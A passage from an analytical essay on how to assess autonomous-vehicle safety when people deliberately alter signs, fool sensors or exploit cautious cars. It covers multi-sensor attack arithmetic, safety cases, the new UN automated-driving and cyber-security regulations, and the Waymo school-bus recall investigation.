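Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day and, when nobody interferes, runs one stop sign per million miles, or one a day. Somebody then alters a stop sign at a junction that the fleet's cars pass 2,000 times a day, and the alteration fools a car half the time. The cars now run this sign 1,000 times a day. If somebody cleans the sign after an hour, and the cars pass at an even rate, they run it about 42 times.

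| Time until the sign is clean | Failures at the altered sign | Natural failures across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 | 0.04 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 7 |

The number of failures such attacks cause in a year is the number of altered signs, multiplied by the hours each one stays up, multiplied by 42. Fewer than nine hours of attack in a year would cause as many failures as the 365 that occur naturally across the fleet. The company can't control how many people alter signs, but it can control much of the time it takes to respond. Making sign recognition ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions would prevent about 330 failures a year, while cleaning a single altered sign after an hour instead of a day would prevent about 960.

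The fleet can help detect the attack. A car passes the junction every 43 seconds on average. If the sign is missing from the map but half the cars recognise it, the company can notice the conflicting detections. If it acts after ten cars have passed, about seven minutes will have gone by and about five cars will have run the sign. It can then tell the other cars to stop there, even before anyone cleans the sign. But if the alteration makes every car miss the sign, there will be no conflicting detections, and the company might learn of the problem only from a complaint or a crash.

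Cleaning one sign doesn't remove the weakness from the software. If people put up 20 copies a day at similar junctions and a software fix takes 30 days, cars will run the signs about 25,000 times, even if each copy lasts only an hour. A company therefore has to respond quickly both at the junction and in its software. ISO/SAE 21434 covers both, since it includes incident response, updates, and the management of known weaknesses until security support for the vehicle ends.

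In this example, a faster response makes errors in the forecast matter less, although how often attacks will happen remains uncertain. If the company responds within an hour, 24 times the forecast number of altered signs will lead to no more failures than the forecast number would with a response time of a day.

### Three sensors and one attacker

The dispute over attack frequency also affects how much protection a car gets from having several sensors. Suppose a car has three separate perception channels, using camera, lidar and radar, and each misses an obstacle once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a billion cases. Now suppose an attack defeats all three channels a tenth of the time:

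| Cases with an attack | All three miss by chance | All three miss because of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | None |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 100 in a billion |

The attack becomes the main cause of such failures once it is present in more than one case in 100 million. For a fleet that drives a million miles a day and meets one such case per mile, that threshold is one attack every 100 days. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce chance failures a thousandfold, but an attack that still worked a tenth of the time would cause as many failures as before.

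Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on a more careful version of this multiplication to show that perception can be safe enough. Their three channels vote on whether a situation is dangerous, so the system fails when two are wrong. They don't require complete independence either. For any two channels, they assume that:

P(both wrong) ≤ c × P(first wrong) × P(second wrong)

Each of the three pairs of channels can agree on a miss or on a ghost (a danger that isn't there). If each channel makes each error with probability at most p, the system errs with probability at most 6cp², where c is 1 if errors are independent and larger if they tend to happen together.

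If p is one in 100,000 per hour and c is 1, the result is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets the target of less than one. Confirming the target directly would take about a billion hours of recorded driving, but testing each channel separately takes about 100,000 hours.

They expect c to be small because of the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar may detect objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect few shared errors in ordinary driving, but they don't apply when an attacker chooses a disturbance because it affects several sensors.

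Suppose an attack happens in one hour in a million and makes the same two channels both miss an object a tenth of the time. Each channel's error rate rises only from 10 to 10.1 per million hours, a change that 100,000 hours of testing couldn't reveal. But the two now miss together about once in 10 million hours instead of once in 10 billion, which raises c from 1 to about 1,000 and makes the system fail about 100 times as often as the target allows. The formula is still correct, but c now depends on how often people attack, and that frequency is what's in dispute.

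Khan and colleagues cite a study in which specially made objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time and got past the cross-checks between those sensors. An attacker with such an object doesn't have to coordinate three separate attacks.

Other attacks on several sensors are harder. Khan and colleagues estimate that to produce their phantom pedestrian on a road, an attacker would need a clear view of the car from roughly 10 to 100 m away, a rough knowledge of how its sensors are aligned, and timing accurate to about 10 to 50 milliseconds. The infrared light would also have to be strong enough to get through the camera's filter. Extra sensors therefore provide some protection, but how much depends on how hard the attack is, not on how rarely the sensors fail by chance.

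Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that under EVITA's scoring rules, an attack that needs several steps gets the rating of its hardest step. An attack that must fool three equally vulnerable sensors therefore gets the same rating as an attack on one, and a designer gains more by adding a sensor that is harder to fool. The rule may understate the difficulty of doing all the steps at the same time.

### People who learn that the car will stop

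Pedestrians and drivers who exploit a car's caution are easier to study than attackers because there are many more of them. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) analyses crossing the street as a game of chicken. In this game, each player wants the other to give way, but a collision is the worst result for both:

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
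| **Pedestrian waits** | Both lose time | Pedestrian loses time |
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Car loses time | Collision |

People have more reason to step in front of a car that stops more reliably. A pedestrian usually waits for a human driver, who may be distracted or unwilling to stop. Suppose a pedestrian will accept a one in 100,000 risk of being hit to save ten seconds. The pedestrian will wait if one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop, but will step out if a self-driving car fails to stop only once in a million times. Millard-Ball argues that people will be able to step in front of self-driving cars with little fear because designers will make the cars avoid risk.

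The rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety have the same effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car with a green light assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. But if the pedestrian steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, the car must brake, because right of way is "given, not taken". Anyone who can judge that distance can stop the car at will, and the car can't discourage them by occasionally failing to stop.

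Drivers have taken advantage of Waymo's cars at stop signs, and other people have exploited robotaxis in different ways. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and posted a video of the method online. They were protesting ahead of a state decision on expanding robotaxi service. In 2024, two men in the city kept a Waymo car waiting by standing in front of it while they asked its passenger for her phone number.

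These incidents show what people are willing to do, but not how often they do it. An average rate can also mislead, because the timing of the cone protest depended on a political decision and the video made the method easy to copy.

Traffic data collected before self-driving cars arrive show how people behave around human drivers. Suppose 1% of pedestrians step out in front of an approaching human driver, and a self-driving car fails to stop for one in a million of those who step out in front of it. An assessor would predict one collision in 100 million encounters. But if people learn that the car always seems to stop, and 20% of them step out, the same car will have 20 collisions in 100 million encounters.

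Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing perception on recordings from many human drivers, and they think the car's own driving has little effect on these data. That is reasonable for perception, because a cyclist looks much the same whoever is driving, but not for how often people step into the road. They also accept that a car's actions affect other road users, and their solution is to replan many times a second. Replanning helps the car respond to each pedestrian, but it doesn't help an assessor predict how many will step out next year.

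An assessor can still give an attacker's behaviour a probability if the estimate is kept up to date. A large fleet meets thousands of pedestrians a day, so the company can measure how often they step out in front of its cars and whether the rate is rising. The estimate applies only to the cars' present behaviour, so the company has to measure again if new software makes them wait longer or leave larger gaps.

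### Making a claim without predicting attacks

An assessor who can't estimate how often attacks will happen can assume the worst, use a range of frequencies, or state only what happens if a particular attack takes place. For the first two approaches, the assessor can do the calculations with stochastic games and interval models.

Assuming the worst gives the strongest guarantee, but can make the car useless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car joining a road at a junction where a building blocks the view. A hidden car could always be approaching fast enough to cause a crash, so a car that allows for every possible speed can never pull out. They therefore let the car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed. Assuming the worst suits precautions that cause little delay, such as always stopping where the map shows a stop sign, even if the camera doesn't detect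 one.

A range of frequencies is more flexible but may be too wide to help. If altered signs like the one in the fleet example stay up for a total of 1 to 1,000 hours a year, they cause 42 to about 42,000 failures, compared with 365 natural ones. An extra 42 failures would hardly matter, but 42,000 would probably stop the service.

The assessor can also work backwards from a limit using the same calculation. Suppose the regulator would accept at most twice the number of failures that occur naturally. That limit would allow eight altered signs a year if the company cleans each sign within an hour, but only one every 2.7 years if cleaning takes a day. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether to expect more than eight altered signs a year.

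A conditional claim leaves out how often attacks happen. In the fleet example, the claim might be, "If someone alters a stop sign within these limits, a car will run it at most half the time, and the company will stop the failures within an hour." Testers can check both parts. Molina-Markham and colleagues tested their stop-sign protection in a similar way, without estimating how often attackers appear.

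A conditional claim can't be added to the natural failure rate to get a total, so it can't show that the car is safer than a human driver when attacks are included. It also doesn't cover attacks outside the stated limits. A manufacturer could choose a weak attack and make an impressive claim about it, so an independent assessor should set the threat model.

Even so, a conditional claim is the most defensible for attackers, because every part of it can be tested before an attack. The assessor can add the backward calculation to show how many attacks the service could tolerate. For road users who exploit the vehicle, a measured and regularly updated frequency is better, because the fleet meets them every day.

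### Data that would narrow the dispute

Companies could publish monthly figures for how often people deliberately block or interfere with their cars, along with the miles driven. The months after someone publicises a new method would be the most informative. If the rate hardly changed, that would support estimating the probability of such acts from past averages, as with car theft. If it rose a hundredfold in a week, those averages would be a poor guide.

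Assessors could also test whether feasibility ratings predict how often attacks happen. Several experts would separately rate the same list of attacks, and after a few years the assessors would check whether those rated "high" had happened more often. Without such a check, nobody knows how well the ratings predict the number of attacks.

Testers could make two other measurements without waiting for real attackers. They could alter signs on a closed test route without warning the staff who monitor the cars, and time how long the staff take to notice and respond. They could also attack complete vehicles and record how often two or three sensor channels fail together. This would replace the assumption that channels fail independently with a measured rate of joint failure for each attack they try.

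## How much evidence is enough before the vehicle is relied on?

Before a car carries passengers without a driver, somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough. The evidence may include a proof about the braking rule, a failure probability from a model, millions of miles of road driving and a report from people who tried to fool the cameras. No formula turns these into one number. Manufacturers combine them in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

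A safety case divides a claim about the vehicle into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, one claim might be that the car will recognise the stop signs in this city, and the evidence might be that the camera recognised 9,990 of 10,000 stop signs in tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and here it must include reasons to think the signs in the tests resemble the signs in the city.

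Safety engineers call a doubt a "defeater" if it would make the argument fail were it true. The evidence may be wrong, perhaps because somebody mislabelled the test images, or it may be right but not support the claim, because the test included only clean signs. Somebody may find a sign in the city that the car fails to obey, which would make the claim false however good the evidence looked. A careful author lists the defeaters, answers as many as possible and states which ones remain.

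### A small case for the stop sign

A safety case for the stop-sign example needs a claim precise enough to be wrong:

*On this city's streets, in dry weather and at up to 15 m/s, the car stops at stop signs at least as reliably as a competent and careful human driver, including signs that someone without access to its computers has altered.*

Each kind of evidence supports part of this claim and leaves a doubt:

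| Evidence | What it can support | A doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the decision rules | The car stops before the line if perception reports the sign at 26.25 m or more | The real brakes may be weaker than the proof assumes |
| Probabilistic model | The car misses about one sign in 1,000 | Something may spoil every look at the same sign |
| Simulation of the full software | The car still stops when other traffic complicates the approach | Simulated signs may be easier to read than real ones |
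| Road record | The fleet has run few signs so far | Hardly anyone may have altered a sign |
| Failed attack | Skilled testers found no alteration that hides the sign | Somebody may search in a better way |

The proof assumes that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². On a worn or gritty surface, the deceleration may be only 4 m/s², and the car then needs 35.6 m to stop. The three looks in the earlier model, at 60, 48.75 and 37.5 m, still come in time. At 3.5 m/s² the car needs 39.6 m, so the third look comes too late and the probability of missing the sign rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Doubt about the brakes can therefore undermine a claim about the camera, and an assessor who checks each branch of the case separately may not notice.

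The map partly reduces the doubt about the model. When branches or dirt cover 2% of signs, the car misses about 1.1% of all signs. If the map contains 98% of the city's stop signs, and the camera reads the unmapped ones as well as the rest, the car runs only about 0.02% of stop signs. But the camera may read the unmapped signs less well, because most will be temporary and a road crew may have propped them up at an odd angle. An attacker can also target a temporary sign, where the map doesn't help at all.

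Small doubts add up. If the main claim depends on five smaller claims all being true, and the assessor is 95% confident in each, their confidence in the main claim could be as low as 75%, or 77% if the doubts are independent. To guarantee 95% overall without knowing how the doubts are related, the assessor needs 99% confidence in each smaller claim.

A failed attack adds some support for the claim, but one successful attack contradicts it. Wang and colleagues found two alterations that hid a stop sign every time from one car on sale, so a claim like the one above would be false for a robotaxi with the same weakness. The manufacturer could repair the software, or it could delete the words about altered signs from the claim, which would remove the contradiction without making anybody safer. Assessors should therefore compare each version of the claim with the previous one.

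### What the new UN rules require

Regulators in the main car markets have agreed on this method. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving and a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185. The forum adopted two because they fall under different treaties. Countries that apply UN Regulations recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The treaty for global technical regulations also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

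According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks these rules, twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Neither text bound any manufacturer straight away. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, still as a draft. It becomes binding after six months, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected this to take about a month.)

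The global regulation has no such date, because each country decides whether to put it into its own law. A country that can't adopt it must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its regulations.

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules apply to systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some conditions, and to more automated systems. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures for finding and controlling risks. The manufacturer must also show that its simulators and test tracks are credible, submit a safety case, monitor its vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events.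 Each vehicle must record data that investigators can read afterwards.

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, writes that no single validation method is sufficient and that regulators expect simulation, controlled tests and real-world data together. A manufacturer can't get approval with road miles alone. Gardner doesn't list mathematical proofs or deliberate attempts to defeat the vehicle separately, but a manufacturer can use both in its safety case.

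The draft's performance requirements are qualitative. Sidley quotes it as requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", that the system detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task, and that it try to make an unavoidable collision less severe. A car would satisfy all three even if impatient drivers kept it waiting at a stop line for hours. An assessor who wants the safety case to cover road users who exploit the car's caution should also ask for a claim about the car's ability to make progress through traffic.

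The general standard is a competent and careful human driver, but this driver remains loosely defined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation that treats the driver as a general concept, and manufacturers must explain how they apply it. They may use crash data from a population of drivers, a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour. The guidance does not rank these options.

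The required distance depends on which drivers the vehicle is compared with. RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death assumes a comparison with average American drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the distance doubles to 550 million miles. No company can drive that far before its first approval, so the safety case has to rest on other evidence.

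The rules also have gaps that their drafters are still trying to close. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The forum's working party sent the guidance document for discussion in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for possible adoption in March 2027.

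### Whose problem is an altered sign?

Vehicles already have to meet a separate regulation on cyber security, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. It requires manufacturers to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks they find and test the protections. The approval authority must refuse approval if the assessment or the tests are inadequate. The authority must also run its own tests on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. By contrast, Sidley reports that authorities "may require" demonstrations or additional tests under the automated-driving rules.

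The cyber security regulation also applies after the sale. Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles for attacks, deal with serious weaknesses within a reasonable time and renew the certificate for their security management at least every three years. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that rates attacks by the effort they take.

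Whether Regulation No. 155 covers a stop sign with stickers on it depends on how it defines cyber security, which is protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". An attacker who sends a false brake command through the car's network clearly threatens such a component. It is less clear that someone who puts a sticker on a sign does, because they don't break into any computer and the camera still records the sign accurately.

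The wider reading can be argued for because the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and requires manufacturers to consider relevant threats besides the ones it lists. A security engineer could reasonably count a pattern designed to defeat the recognition software as a threat. But a manufacturer could just as reasonably reply that no component was under threat. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the working party approved a supplement in September 2026 that clarifies the regulation's scope.

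The automated-driving rules are a firmer basis, because they concern what the vehicle does on the road. A car that drives past an altered stop sign has failed to respond to something relevant to driving, whoever altered it. On this reading, the two regimes divide the adversaries as follows:

| What the adversary does | Cyber security (No. 155) | Automated driving (No. 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends false data through the car's computers | Covered | Covered if it affects driving |
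| Dazzles the camera with a laser | Probably covered, as a threat to an electronic component | Covered |
| Alters a stop sign | Arguable | Covered |
| Steps out to make the car stop | Not covered | Covered if there is a danger of collision |

Comparing the car with a careful human driver helps separate attacks that deceive only machines from those that deceive people too. In MITRE's threat model, the alteration to the stop sign is too slight for passers-by to notice, so a careful driver would still stop. A car that doesn't stop is therefore worse than the human driver at that sign, and we can conclude this without estimating how often people alter signs. If someone saws the sign off its post, the human driver may miss the junction too. The comparison still understates the danger of attacks that deceive only machines, because one pattern can defeat every car with the same software.

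A company's security and safety engineers might each leave an altered sign to the other team, because the security engineers find no intrusion and the safety engineers regard a deliberate act as a security matter. Reporting could have the same gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant control unit. An altered sign does not threaten a control unit, so a manufacturer might report it as an ordinary perception failure, or not recognise it as deliberate.

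Voluntary standards help assign the work. ISO 21448 covers inadequate functions, such as a camera system that misreads a sign. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data that engineers use to train and test it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case should address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes a further standard on demonstrating the safety of highly automated vehicles, which outlines cyber security considerations.

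### A number to meet or a case to argue

Some people want regulators to set a numerical limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a limit of less than one safety-critical perception error per billion hours. American law also supports this approach, since federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley explains. Such standards suit a country where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, because a regulator who suspects a false certificate can check it by repeating the test.

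A comparator without a number leaves a wide choice of rates. If a new company had three injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, its rate would be 55% lower than the human rate that Waymo uses (6.71), but more than twice the rate that Teoh and colleagues give (about 1.3). A good assessor would question the choice of rate, but the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses first.

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). At the vote, the international associations of car makers and suppliers praised the flexibility this leaves for innovation. Their members have an interest in keeping the tests few, since they would have to pass them. China's representative said in January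 that her country was basing its national regulation on the UN draft but adding more detailed provisions.

An argued case has more important advantages than flexibility. Manufacturers can train their cars for a fixed test, as MITRE's researchers warn. A numerical limit can also hide the assumption that matters most, such as that the signs in the test are like those on the road. If the limit is one missed sign in 1,000 and the test uses only clean signs, the car with the hidden weakness passes because it misses about 0.6 in 1,000, even though it misses 11 in 1,000 on the city's real signs.

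A safety case can be so vague that no evidence could contradict it. For example, "the car handles altered signs adequately" commits the manufacturer to nothing. A better safety case makes a numerical claim, such as "the car runs fewer than one stop sign in 1,000", and explains which signs the number covers and why the test represents them. A regulator can then dispute the number or the explanation. A claim about attackers can be conditional.

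After approval, the company and the regulator can also use numbers to agree in advance on what would make them withdraw the car. Waiting for crashes is a poor plan, so the European Commission has been studying earlier warning signs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' 2026 listing, its researchers tested several measures on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832.

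These measures suit ordinary driving better than attacks. They give no warning when an attacker hides the vehicle in front from the car, or when there is no vehicle in front, as may happen when a car is about to run an altered stop sign on an empty street. A regulator who wants early warning of attacks needs another measure, such as the number of junctions where the fleet's cars classify the same sign differently.

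### Waymo and the school buses

A recent American case, which involved no adversary, shows how hard it can be to confirm that a change has worked. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began a preliminary investigation after reports that Waymo's cars had broken these rules. In December, Waymo announced a voluntary software recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over a defect that could make a car slow down or stop for the bus and then drive past it anyway.

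Waymo said it finished installing the remedy in November 2025. But most of the known violations happened after that, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations. Waymo replied that its vehicles had improved significantly around school buses and that it had received no citations since March.

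The query is not yet a finding. More violations after the update than before could mean that the update failed, or that the cars encountered many more buses. But if the safety case included the claim that the updated cars stop for school buses, the violations after the update contradicted that claim, regardless of earlier test results.

Waymo's period without citations is also evidence, and its strength depends on how often the cars were cited before. Schools are open for perhaps five months between March and early November. If the cars had still been getting one citation a month, the probability of five months without any would be 0.7%. At one every two months, it would be 8%, which makes luck a plausible explanation. A violation also leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it.

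A count of encounters would be better. If the updated cars meet 3,000 school buses with their lights flashing and stop properly for every one, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 such encounters, provided that the encounters are typical and independent. The company could take that count from its own recordings, and the regulator could have independent reviewers check a sample. After every software update, the assessor would have to decide again how much the old encounters still count.

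The crash record would hardly have helped, because passing a stopped school bus seldom injures anyone. A fleet can do this repeatedly and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It can also have a weakness to altered signs without this showing in its crash record. Service data is less useful for checking whether a repair has worked against an attack, because school buses are back on the road every school day, while an attacker may not return. Testers can instead put up the same altered sign again after the repair, but they should also try new alterations, because the repair may have taught the car to recognise only the old one.

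### What would settle the dispute

If companies published their safety cases, outsiders could check whether argued cases work. For example, if a company claims in its case that its cars will run fewer than one stop sign in 1,000, outsiders can compare that figure with later service reports. After a few years, regulators could see whether cases with precise numerical claims had predicted failures better than cases without them. If they hadn't, supporters of thresholds would lose one of their main arguments.

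Companies will reasonably object that publishing a list of unanswered doubts would help attackers. They could publish the claims, the numbers and the threat model, and show the doubts only to regulators and independent testers. Regulation No. 155 already requires authorities to share their assessment methods and approvals with one another through a secure database.

Independent attack tests would check how good the approvals are. A test team could spend three months attacking each of ten vehicles whose safety cases authorities have accepted, using the threat model stated in each case. If the team defeated seven of them, the authorities would be accepting weak arguments. Repeating the exercise with vehicles that had passed fixed numerical tests would show which method lets more weaknesses through. The testers should receive the source code, and the company should not choose who they are.

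The most basic need is incident data that separate deliberate causes from accidental ones. An incident report could have a cause field with separate entries for falsified sensor input, tampering with the computers, people exploiting the car's caution, accidental causes and "unknown". The "unknown" entry is needed to show how uncertain the deliberate share is. If a fleet runs 100 stop signs, and investigators trace 5 cases to tampering and 35 to weather or wear, the other 60 are unknown, so the deliberate share could be anywhere from 5% to 65%.

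Investigators can reduce the unknown share only if the car keeps the right data. The UN rules require a recorder for safety-relevant events, with protection against manipulation. But if an attacker has hidden a stop sign, the car's recorded scene description looks the same as if the junction never had one. Investigators also need the original camera images from the approach and a photograph of the sign taken before the city cleans it.
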